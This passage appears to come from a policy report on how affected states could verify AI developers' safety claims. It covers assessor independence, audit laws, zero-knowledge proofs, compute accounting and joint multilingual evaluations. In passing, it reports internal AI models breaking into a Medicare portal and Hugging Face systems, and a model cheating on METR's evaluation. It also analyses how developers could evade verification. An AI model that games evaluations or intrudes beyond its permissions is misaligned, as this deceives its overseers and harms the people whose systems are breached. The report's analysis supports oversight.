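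The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more worrying. Internal models were responsible for the Medicare breach and most of the Hugging Face breach. If Transluce found that such a model tended to break into websites, it could not tell the public. It would give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) says nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The committee might act on the warning, but the terms Transluce describes do not provide for warning Australia.

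Apollo's rules on talking to staff also require its team to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with someone who contacts the team without OpenAI's advance approval, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). So an employee who was nervous after the October dismissals could not quietly take a concern to Apollo. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means.

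Critics said OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can give each assessor different terms. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

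thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the job Amodei had described. He compared Goodfire's role to contract work. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's refusal counts in its favour, but the episode shows that a successful verifier can become a takeover target for the company it checks.

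The assessments could still produce valuable research. METR, for example, can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. But OpenAI chose all four assessors and controls much of what they can see. A foreign government should therefore treat a report that finds no problems as evidence about the specific matters examined, not as a general endorsement of the company.

### Six ways to organise verification

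Laws or industry rules could take some of these decisions away from developers. The table compares two California laws, an Illinois law, a bill in Congress, the voluntary accord between the White House and AI companies, and a standards body that companies are discussing. The state-law entries rely on Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, and "not reported" means neither its summary nor the press coverage settles the point.

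| Scheme | Who selects and pays the verifier | Who accredits and disciplines it | Who sees the findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 813, signed September 2026 | Not reported; developers currently sign contracts with evaluators | A state agency convenes groups to write standards and procedures; penalties not reported | Not reported |
| California AB 1405, signed September 2026 | Not reported | A state registry; unregistered auditors may not offer or conduct audits | Not reported |
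| Illinois SB 315, enacted 2026 | Developers must arrange a yearly audit, so they probably choose and pay | Not reported | The law sets publication requirements |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, a bill | Not reported; the model behind it is a market of licensed verifiers | The government would license verifiers under that model | Not reported |
| White House accord, voluntary | The company | No accrediting or disciplinary body reported | No duty to publish reported |
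| Industry standards body, under discussion | Undecided; the body might test models itself | Undecided; an industry regulator for finance is the suggested model | Undecided |

California's laws could keep out incompetent or dishonest auditors, but Gujarat's experience suggests that a registry of auditors will not be enough if developers still choose and pay their auditors. Illinois does more to ensure that audits happen by requiring developers to have one every year. Its law also covers auditors' access and the publication of results, which could reduce two of the pressures described above.

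The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would use independent verification organisations. The policy non-profit Fathom, which helped draft parts of the bill, proposes that the government license these organisations to test whether companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, verifiers could start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients. A licence would help if the government were willing to withdraw it, but a regulator might hesitate to do so when few verifiers were available. OpenAI's support for the bill doesn't make it weak, but lawmakers should check that it would let verifiers publish findings that OpenAI dislikes.

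The White House accord gives companies the most discretion. It asks them to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI could therefore cite its work with assessors it had chosen, on terms it had negotiated, as evidence that it was meeting those commitments.

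Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed a body that would test advanced models before release, according to CNN reporting cited by Rubio-Licht. The idea follows a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American brokerage firms. Such a body could assign testers and pay them from common funds, as Gujarat's experiment did. But if its member companies controlled its budget and leadership, they might all prefer lenient testing. Elon Musk suggested that rival companies, including some from China, should test one another's models. Rivals would have reason to look hard for faults, but also to exaggerate them and to learn trade secrets.

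Honest findings will not reduce much risk unless somebody acts on them. Gujarat's plants cleaned up under a regulator that could shut them down. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own, and that companies should have to fix the faults testers find. The centre's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

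As reported, none of the six schemes lets foreign governments help choose the verifier or gives them a right to its confidential findings. Illinois's publication rules may help these governments most, since they can read whatever becomes public. An industry body could choose to share its results, but a company could object.

Other countries do have some influence. Nearly 30 have supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Finland's foreign ministry. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, told Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries could combine their economic weight with California's to press companies to follow the statement's guidelines. California's standards are still at an early stage, and Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 813, has called on other nations to help create standards committees. Foreign experts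 who joined that work could ask for rules requiring verifiers to warn affected states as well as the developer.

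## How can a claim be checked without exposing secrets?

A developer can have good reason to deny a foreign verifier access, because much of the evidence is secret. Anyone who copied a model's weights could run it without its safeguards, and rivals could use its training methods. If a government uses the model for defence work, its logs may contain military information. The verifier also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that saw them in advance could train the model to pass.

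Ideally, the verifier would learn whether the claim is true and nothing else. An inspector could come close by examining everything in a locked room and reporting only "yes" or "no". But the developer would have to trust the inspector not to copy anything, and the affected state would have to trust that nobody had bribed or fooled the inspector. Cryptography and special hardware can reduce the trust each side needs.

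### Hashes, protected chips and zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight in a model's file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash, or to find two files that share one. A developer can therefore publish a model's hash today and keep the model secret. If it later shows somebody a different model, the hashes will not match. When the secret is easy to guess, such as a one-word answer, an outsider could hash every candidate until one matched, so the developer should add a long random number to the secret before hashing it.

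A hash shows only that two files are the same. To show how a file was used, a developer can use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that shields programs and data from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. The chip holds a private key and uses it to sign a statement of which program ran, on which data, and with what result. NVIDIA calls its version Confidential Computing.

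*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how two parties could run an evaluation without revealing their secrets to each other. Each party first reads the program that will handle both secrets, then supplies its own in encrypted form. The program releases only the result they agreed on. Britain's AISI has piloted confidential safety evaluations along these lines with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software.

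The signed statement is only as reliable as the chip that signs it. A developer that extracted the chip's private key could sign any result, and one that owns the chips can spend months attacking them in private. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these technologies. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module.

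A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and the verifier doesn't have to trust the developer's chip. For example, the developer could prove that a particular secret model produced a particular answer to a particular prompt. The developer's computer turns the calculation into equations that hold only if every step was correct, and the verifier checks them at random points.

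A few random checks are enough because two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than one million points. If the verifier picks a point at random from 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, a false equation has at most about a 3 in 10<sup>33</sup> chance of passing. The developer also mixes in random numbers so that the values the verifier sees reveal nothing about the weights.

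The main drawback is the time needed to produce the proof. In tests for *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a small model, although checking the proof took only 2.4 seconds. Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) per token, while a recent system called FlashProve took 0.56 trillionths on a newer chip.

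At zkLLM's rate, one chip would need about 50 minutes to prove 1,000 tokens of work by a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. At FlashProve's rate, it would need 56 seconds, so proving the results of a short question-and-answer test now looks practical. A single attempt at The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated network attacks, could use 100 million tokens, which would take one chip about 65 days to prove even at FlashProve's rate. The true figure would be higher, because FlashProve's rate comes from texts of about 1,000 tokens, and each token takes longer to prove in a longer text.

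Some of the fastest methods protect secrets less well. Sable's proofs are not yet zero-knowledge, so they can show that an answer is right but don't guarantee that the weights stay hidden. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes an alternative to zkLLM that takes 12 milliseconds to check, but it reveals some of the model's weights. The length of a proof can also reveal something about a model's design. *NanoZK* (2026) avoids this by keeping every partial proof under 4 kilobytes, though its tests used small models.

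### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an American developer claims that its new model cannot take over a small company's network. AISI wants to test the claim without seeing the weights, and then to confirm that customers get the model it tested. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running the model in a trusted execution environment both times and comparing the hashes. The full process might look like this:

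| Step | What it proves | What it assumes | How mature it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer publishes a hash of the model and its software, and AISI publishes a hash of its test | Neither side changed its files afterwards | The hash function is secure | In everyday use |
| Both sides read and approve the program that will run the test | The program releases only the agreed result | They would notice a hidden function | Practical for a short program, hard for everything underneath it |
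| A protected chip runs the test and signs the result together with both hashes | This model got this result on this test | Nobody has extracted the chip's key or tampered with the chip | AISI has run a pilot; current chips may not withstand a determined state |
| Servers that customers use sign the hash of the model they have loaded | Those servers have the tested model | Every relevant server takes part, and its chip is secure | Scher and Thiergart estimated one to four years in 2024 |
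| AISI repeats some questions as an ordinary customer | The public model behaves much like the tested one | The developer does not recognise AISI's questions | Available now |

The first step does not prove that the developer handed over the right model. The developer could submit a weak model, pass the test and keep a stronger one for its own use. The fourth step would expose the switch if the stronger model reached customers, but the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal ran on an internal model. To cover such cases, the fourth step would have to include the developer's internal servers, and the verifier would need a way to check that the list of servers was complete.

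Exact matching also causes trouble for honest developers, who often adjust a model between testing and release. Any change to the weights alters the hash, even one that makes no practical difference. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping secure records of every change, which could show that the released model is a slightly modified version of the tested one. The verifier would still have to decide which changes were harmless, since a small change can weaken a safeguard.

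When Scher and Thiergart wrote, Confidential Computing on NVIDIA's H100 worked only for models running on a single chip, and large models need several. They also noted that NVIDIA had not designed the feature to withstand advanced physical attacks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's March 2026 *Summary* of their work says that basic versions should be available soon, but that existing chips probably still could not resist a well-resourced state.

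The more the process protects the developer's secrets, the less the verifier can learn about why the model passed. METR looked at what GPT-5.6 Sol did and discovered that it was cheating. If METR had received only a signed score, it might have reported the score as genuine. Baker and colleagues suggest letting human auditors see a small, fixed amount of extra information, or using AI auditors that investigate freely and then have their memories wiped. An AI auditor could see far more than the developer would show a person, but both sides would have to trust it, and METR found that the model it used to analyse transcripts made errors.

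### Compute accounting

Some claims concern how much training a developer did. One way to check them is compute accounting, which means verifying that declared, permitted activities explain the work done by a large stock of AI chips. It relies on chips being physical objects that inspectors can count, unlike algorithms and datasets, which anyone can copy.

Imagine an agreement that bans training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a data centre with 10,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, but typically achieves 40% of that because it spends time waiting for data. The whole data centre then performs

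10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second.

Dividing 10<sup>26</sup> by this rate gives 25 million seconds, or about 289 days. With ten times as many chips, the same run would take 29 days.

The 40% figure is the weak point because utilisation varies widely. Baker and colleagues report that it can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, hardware and software, and that training commonly reaches about 50%. At 50%, the data centre would reach the limit in 231 days, and at 90% in 129 days. So if the chips had run for only 100 days, the verifier could be confident that these chips alone had not broken the limit.

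After a year at 50%, the chips could have performed about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The developer would have to show that at least 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> of these were used for something other than a single training run, such as answering customers' requests. If the chips had run at only 40%, an honest developer would struggle to show this, because some of the operations it had to explain never happened. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers could help developers run their chips more efficiently, which would reduce such false alarms.

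A verifier can check the declared work by re-running parts of it. A developer normally saves copies of a model during training. The verifier picks two consecutive copies at random, repeats the training between them on computers that both sides trust, and sees whether the result matches the later copy. If 5% of the declared segments were false, checking 60 randomly chosen segments would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one false segment.

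A careful cheat would falsify far fewer segments. A developer could join records from separate training runs to create a history that is wrong only at the joins. With ten false joins among 10,000 segments, 60 random checks would have only a 6% chance of finding one. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend also running tests that need little computation on every segment, such as checks for sudden jumps in the weights.

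Re-running a computation to check it requires a computer that both sides trust with the model. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove that requirement, but they are slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that, for a 13-billion-parameter model, the proof for a 512-token sample took 131 seconds, not counting the time needed to commit to the weights. A training run on ten trillion tokens contains about 20 billion such samples, so a verifier could check only a tiny fraction of them.

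Accurate records can also leave room for hidden computation. To save memory, chips often calculate the same intermediate results twice during training. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that requires 10<sup>25</sup> operations but uses 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> because of this repetition. A developer could claim to have repeated the work but use the extra operations for something else. Power meters and other sensors can help detect this, but they give only an estimate.

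Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of about 128 chips with slow connections between groups. The connections would be fast enough to carry text to and from users, but too slow for the constant exchange of data that large-scale training needs. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart thought this approach could be ready within a year. Better methods of training across distant data centres would make it less effective, and the slow connections might also block legitimate uses such as generating video.

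None of these methods can account for chips that inspectors don't know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a state could do forbidden research in a secret data centre and use the results in a larger run on monitored chips. The larger run might look normal unless inspectors also reviewed its methods.

Even an exact count of the operations used in training would not show that a model is safe. The count does not reveal whether the training data included dangerous biology, whether the model refuses harmful requests, or what it does when using a browser unsupervised. Better algorithms also allow developers to reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a limit that excludes dangerous models this year may not do so next year. Scher and Thiergart treat the size of a training run as a rough proxy for danger and expect the proxy to become less useful.

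Compute accounting is better suited to claims about procedure, such as OpenAI's claim that it paused certain training for two weeks. If OpenAI listed the paused runs, a verifier could check whether other work accounted for its chip use during that time.

### Six ways to check on a state

Baker and colleagues wrote their report, a RAND working paper, in July 2025 with agreements between rival governments in mind. It covers rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. A verifier would need to establish four things:

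- the developer did the work it declared;
- that work followed the rules;
- known data centres did no large undeclared work;
- no large data centres remain hidden.

A cheat has to defeat only the weakest of these checks. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six largely separate "layers" of verification, each of which would address all four points:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
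| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they run | Flaws in the chips, which may be impossible to repair |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Nobody has solved how to confirm from the data that only the declared program ran |
| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors estimate how hard the chips worked, and trusted computers re-run some of the declared work | Too imprecise to catch small violations |
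| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations to the verifier in private | A small, loyal group may keep the secret |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The first layer would give the clearest view of what chips do, but replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Network taps and sensors could work with existing chips and be designed for security instead of speed. But a tap on the fastest connections could fill a one-terabyte drive in about a second, so it would have to discard most of the data. Both sides would also have to trust the devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record fingerprints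 of all the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips without a processor that both sides trust. The fingerprints would be raw evidence, so the verifier would still have to work out whether the activity was allowed.

The last three layers need no new technology. Large AI projects involve many people who might talk. For example, OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, 85 of them as core contributors. To protect whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues would require many employees to regularly visit an office run by the verifier, so that a visit would not identify someone as a whistleblower. This protection may become less useful as AI takes over more of the work, because fewer people will know what a company is doing.

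### How soon could this work?

Scher and Thiergart thought many agreements could probably be verified even at short notice, although most of the mechanisms they reviewed needed years of research. If a government made the work a priority, they expected minimal versions within months and more robust ones within a few years. Until then, states could rely on inspectors who enter data centres, count the chips and read the code, so that checking what the chips ran wouldn't require the chips to be perfectly secure.

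In *Verification for International AI Governance*, also published in July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues were less hopeful about the present, judging that states could not yet verify rules on computations in data centres but could after five years of serious effort. They proposed installing simple monitoring hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre, inspected by both sides, that could run tests without revealing secrets. They expected verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years, because the devices move around and armies will not want foreigners examining them.

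Much of the disagreement about what is possible today seems to come from different political assumptions. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments want an agreement badly enough to let inspectors in. Harack and colleagues assume that governments may use AI for sensitive military work and still have to prove that they are following detailed rules. They also assume that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, which would make inspections much harder. If so, states that mainly want to count chips could start soon, but rivals that want to check how each other's models behave would have to wait.

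Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every problem they identified, but warned that a state could probably get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until researchers had made substantial progress. They do not say when the full system would be ready. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, but their results would be less certain.

All three reports find verification feasible in principle, but they are not fully independent. Miles Brundage, who also led the work on assurance levels, is an author of both July 2025 reports, and Scher co-wrote Harack and colleagues' report as well as his own. Later research has not removed the main obstacles. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that any of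 their mechanisms would withstand a superintelligent AI trying to defeat them.

### How Britain and Norway measured a secret

In nuclear arms control, two countries have built equipment to check a secret that only one of them could know. If Britain promised to dismantle a warhead, other countries would want proof. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping states without nuclear weapons to acquire them, so it could not let foreign inspectors look inside the warhead. In 2007 Britain began working on this problem with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons.

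In 2009, Britain and Norway rehearsed an inspection in Norway and swapped roles, so that the Norwegians played the nuclear-armed state and the British played the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt replaced plutonium, so no real weapon secrets were at risk. The inspectors used seals and records to follow a mock weapon through its dismantling, while the Norwegians controlled what the inspectors could see.

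The two countries also designed a measuring device together. Radioactive materials emit gamma rays in recognisable patterns, but the full pattern from a warhead could reveal details of its design. The countries therefore built in an "information barrier", electronics that compared the measurement with agreed criteria and showed inspectors only a green or red light. Because both sides had worked on the design and kept it simple, each could examine the device for hidden functions. A computer that runs an AI evaluation would be much harder to examine.

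Both sides could agree on a design and still distrust the finished device. The host needed to be sure that the device would not leak information or endanger the warhead, while the inspectors needed to be sure that the host had not rigged the light. Whichever side had the device last could have altered it. After a measurement on a real warhead, the host might also refuse to release the device in case it had stored secrets. One partial remedy is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

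The project also did not resolve how inspectors could know that the object was a warhead. A green light could show that a container held the expected kind of radioactive material, but a fake warhead might contain the same material. If the host presented a fake at the start, inspectors would use the seals to track that fake. An AI developer can mislead inspectors in a similar way by publishing the hash of a harmless model.

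## When would an affected state accept a verifier's findings?

An affected state accepts a finding when it acts on it. It might let its hospitals use a model, or decide not to prepare for an attack that the developer says the model cannot carry out. Britain and Norway had reason to trust their measuring device because they designed it together and could both take it apart. Most states will not help test an American model and will see only a report, so they need other reasons to believe it.

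### What a state should ask of a verifier

The verifier has to be competent, because an honest one with a bad test can pass a dangerous model. A government can check the verifier's competence without being able to run the test itself. If testers tune their prompts and settings on the same questions that produce the final score, the score may not hold for new questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes and suggests keeping back 20 to 30% of the questions for the final run. Two or three specialists in a ministry could read the verifier's records to see whether it kept questions back.

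Independence from the developer is the more familiar requirement. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, says that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. It also calls for several evaluators at each company, who should be free to say publicly where they disagree.

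An affected state also has to consider the home state's interests. The US government's AI testing institute, CAISI, will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network, according to NIST (2026), the standards agency it belongs to. That is normal for a national body, but the United States may want to sell a model abroad, or keep quiet about an ability that its own agencies use. A foreign government can't assume that CAISI would tell it about a problem in either case. Yet a home state's institute may also get the best access, so an affected state may have to choose between that institute's findings and those of a neutral verifier that saw little.

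The verifier also needs enough access for the claim at hand, and should list what the developer refused.

The state should also be able to find out exactly how the verifier got its result. NAAIMES recommends keeping full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the model version, the company that hosted it, the test code and all the settings. Even with these records, a second team will not get identical answers, because a model's output varies between runs, and two hosts may serve the same model with noticeably different abilities. The second team's result confirms the finding if it falls within the first team's reported range of uncertainty.

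A sound test result may not apply to an affected state if the test didn't cover its languages or infrastructure. When the network tested safeguards in ten languages, models answering in Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, among others, sometimes opened with a warning and then gave partial instructions for the harmful act. An English-only test would have missed this. Similarly, a simulated attack on common office software is weak evidence about the older control systems that may run a country's power stations.

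An affected state needs to receive adverse findings while it can still act on them. OpenAI took four weeks to tell Australia about a breach it had already documented, and a verifier could easily take longer if it had to wait for the developer to approve its report. Publishing a flaw before anybody has fixed it would help attackers, so the verifier should first warn affected governments privately, by a fixed deadline and through a contact agreed in advance.

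Finally, the state should have a right to question the verifier and repeat some of the work, though it might rarely use that right. In Gujarat, auditors reported far more honestly under a system in which somebody rechecked a fifth of their readings.

### How much doubt does a pass remove?

Suppose a state thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer's claim is false. Suppose also that a sound verifier catches 80% of false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. Out of 1,000 such claims, 200 are false and 800 are true. The verifier passes 40 of the false claims and 760 of the true ones, so 40 of the 800 passed claims are false. A pass therefore lowers the state's estimate of the chance that the claim is false from 20% to 5%.

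Now suppose the state also sees a 30% chance that the verifier passes everything, because of fear, money or pressure from its government. The expected number of false claims that pass is

0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 200 = 88,

and the expected number of true claims that pass is

0.7 × 760 + 0.3 × 800 = 772.

The remaining doubt is 88 ÷ 860, or about 10%.

| What the state believes about the verifier | False claims passed | All claims passed | Doubt left after a pass |
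| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is sound | 40 | 800 | 5% |
| 30% chance that it passes everything | 88 | 860 | 10% |
| The same 30% chance, but its tests catch every false claim when it uses them | 60 | 832 | 7% |
| It certainly passes everything | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |

Verifiers should worry most about the third row. Perfect tests from a body of doubtful independence leave a state with more doubt than mediocre tests from a body it trusts. A verifier whose independence is in doubt would gain more from changing who pays it, or from opening its records, than from building a better test.

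Whether a state can accept a 10% chance that a claim is false depends on the stakes. If the chance is 5%, the state should accept the claim as long as trusting a false one would do it no more than 19 times as much harm as refusing a true one. At 10%, the limit is about 9 times. A government deciding whether clerks may use a chatbot could accept either risk, but one worried about an epidemic probably couldn't.

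Suspicion of leniency does not weaken a rejection, because a verifier that passes everything would never issue one. In this example, a rejected claim has an 80% chance of being false whichever of the first two rows applies. (A state that suspected the verifier of sabotaging foreign rivals would need a different calculation.) Verifiers can therefore earn trust by publishing rejections. If the verifier passes five claims in a row, the state's suspicion that it passes everything should rise from 30% to 57%, but one rejection that others can confirm would remove that suspicion.

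The state could also have a second verifier check the claim. If it knew that verifier was sound, and the two made their mistakes independently, a second pass would cut the doubt from 10% to about 2%. If both used the same test with the same blind spot, a second pass would barely reduce the doubt.

### Why Europe stopped relying on US approval of the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have long accepted one another's findings. In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated the certificate. EASA's head, Patrick Ky, later told the European Parliament that an EU–US agreement in force since 2011 had progressively reduced European involvement in projects the FAA approved (AIN, *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service*, 2021).

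EASA therefore did not repeat the whole examination. The *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) lists what EASA examined closely, including the new engine, the cockpit displays and the electronically controlled wing spoilers. EASA did not give the same attention to MCAS, which is flight-control software, because nobody had adequately pointed out that it was new or critical.

The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software took its readings from a single sensor. When the sensor failed, the software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had classified unintended MCAS movements as less dangerous than they were, which allowed the company to analyse them less rigorously. The FAA had also delegated parts of the certification to Boeing, according to Australian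 Aviation's *EASA states “pre-conditions” for Boeing 737 MAX’s return*. For those parts, European passengers were relying on EASA, which relied on the FAA, which relied on Boeing.

EASA kept relying on the FAA after the first crash, and endorsed the FAA's emergency instructions to pilots on the day they came out. After the second crash, it stopped relying on the FAA. China told its airlines to ground the aircraft on 11 March 2019, and EASA followed on 12 March with an order that also covered foreign airlines flying to Europe. The FAA, the home state's regulator, had certified the aircraft and presumably knew the most about it, but was among the last to act, on 13 March, the same day as Canada.

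Wings Magazine lists the four conditions EASA then set for the aircraft's return. Investigators had to understand the two accidents well enough, EASA had to approve Boeing's design changes and make them mandatory, pilots had to receive adequate training, and EASA had to finish a wider design review of its own. About 20 of its experts worked on the aircraft for about 20 months, according to EASA (2020). Claims Journal's *Boeing 737 MAX to Fly Again in Europe, Angering Some Crash Relatives* (2021) reports that the independent review irked Boeing and some US officials.

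It turned out to be worth the trouble. EASA flew the aircraft, ran simulator sessions with its own pilots, and audited Boeing and the supplier of the flight-control computer. The review found that:

- a fault in one bundle of wires could also force the nose down, which the original certification should have ruled out;
- some results in the simulator did not match the results recorded in Boeing's documents;
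- the emergency procedure for unreliable speed readings gave pilots an excessive workload;
- Boeing had not justified its assumption about how quickly pilots would recognise certain autopilot problems, so EASA doubled the time from half a second to one second.

Ky said that EASA "did not rely on others to do this for us", which was very nearly true. The pandemic limited EASA's time in Boeing's simulator, and a footnote to its report disclosed that for one failure case it had relied partly on tests by other authorities and planned to complete the testing later. Relying on someone else's work for one named point, and disclosing it, is much safer than the kind of reliance that had let MCAS through certification.

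EASA cleared the aircraft in January 2021, after Boeing changed the software and wiring and airlines faced new training requirements. It published its reasoning and got Boeing to commit to further improvements with deadlines. It also said it would take a more independent role on American aircraft from then on, so the old arrangement did not come back. Some relatives of the dead did not accept the new finding.

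The most useful lesson for AI is that a government could miss a danger if it tests only the abilities a developer describes in its system card. EASA had competent staff and a treaty partner, but it still missed MCAS because it relied on what others had listed as new to decide what to examine. The comparison is limited because EASA could keep the MAX grounded until Boeing answered its questions, whereas an AI model can harm a country that never approved it.

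### The international network and its joint tests

The nearest thing to a shared verifier for AI is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, they changed its name and mandate after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and now concentrate on how to measure AI systems. It does not certify models and has no power to inspect anyone.

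The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint tests. The Network explained at the time that the first, a pilot in November 2024, ran one model through two testing platforms so that members could compare their methods and discuss how the differences affected results.

The second was the ten-language test, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). It started with 699 English prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Members translated these into nine other languages or checked the translations. Singapore's institute ran two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on the prompts in all ten languages. An AI judge and human speakers then assessed whether each answer was acceptable, and the humans' verdict counted when the two disagreed.

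Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, including in widely used languages such as Mandarin and Japanese, though results in every language were within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. The figures are only indicative because each language was tested in a single run and most had few human assessors. Some translated prompts still contained English names, which made the test less realistic. Vij and colleagues concluded that the AI judge was promising as a first check but that people still had to review its work, especially where the harm was subtle.

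The third exercise tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes two changes prompted by the earlier work: using two AI judges instead of one, and recording more about the quality of the answers. France and South Korea also ran variations of their own.

Members repeated some of each other's work, as an affected state would want. In the second exercise, Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems to see whether the computing set-up affected the results. But Singapore had designed the tests, so rerunning them was more likely to reveal a technical fault than a bad question.

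*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who did what in all three exercises. The institutes that led each one also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, began by assessing answers. By the third exercise it was building new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it had run a model. Kenya's name on a report is therefore weak evidence that Kenya checked the result, although they note that the lack of a record doesn't show whether it could have repeated the test alone.

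The US is not on the list of participants in the second exercise or on UK AISI's list for the third. A foreign government could take this as a sign that the joint findings are independent of the main home state, or that the country with the most power over leading developers has little commitment to them.

Members agree on many points, including that others should in principle be able to repeat an evaluation and that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists questions the San Diego meeting left open, such as how far reports should follow a standard template, whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability leads to harm, and how to test a complete system instead of a bare model.

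For an affected state, the hardest open question is how much evaluators should disclose. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute has since argued for disclosing a test's purpose and method while withholding dangerous datasets and jailbreak details. That seems right for the public version of a report. A government that might be the target of a jailbreak has a good claim to see more, but it isn't clear that a state outside the network would get to.

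### Can states outside the network use its findings?

Governments outside the NAAIMES network can use its methods. NAAIMES wrote its July 2026 guide with them in mind, and the prompts from the ten-language test are public. A country whose language was not among the ten could translate the 699 prompts, run them on any model its citizens use, and have local speakers assess the answers.

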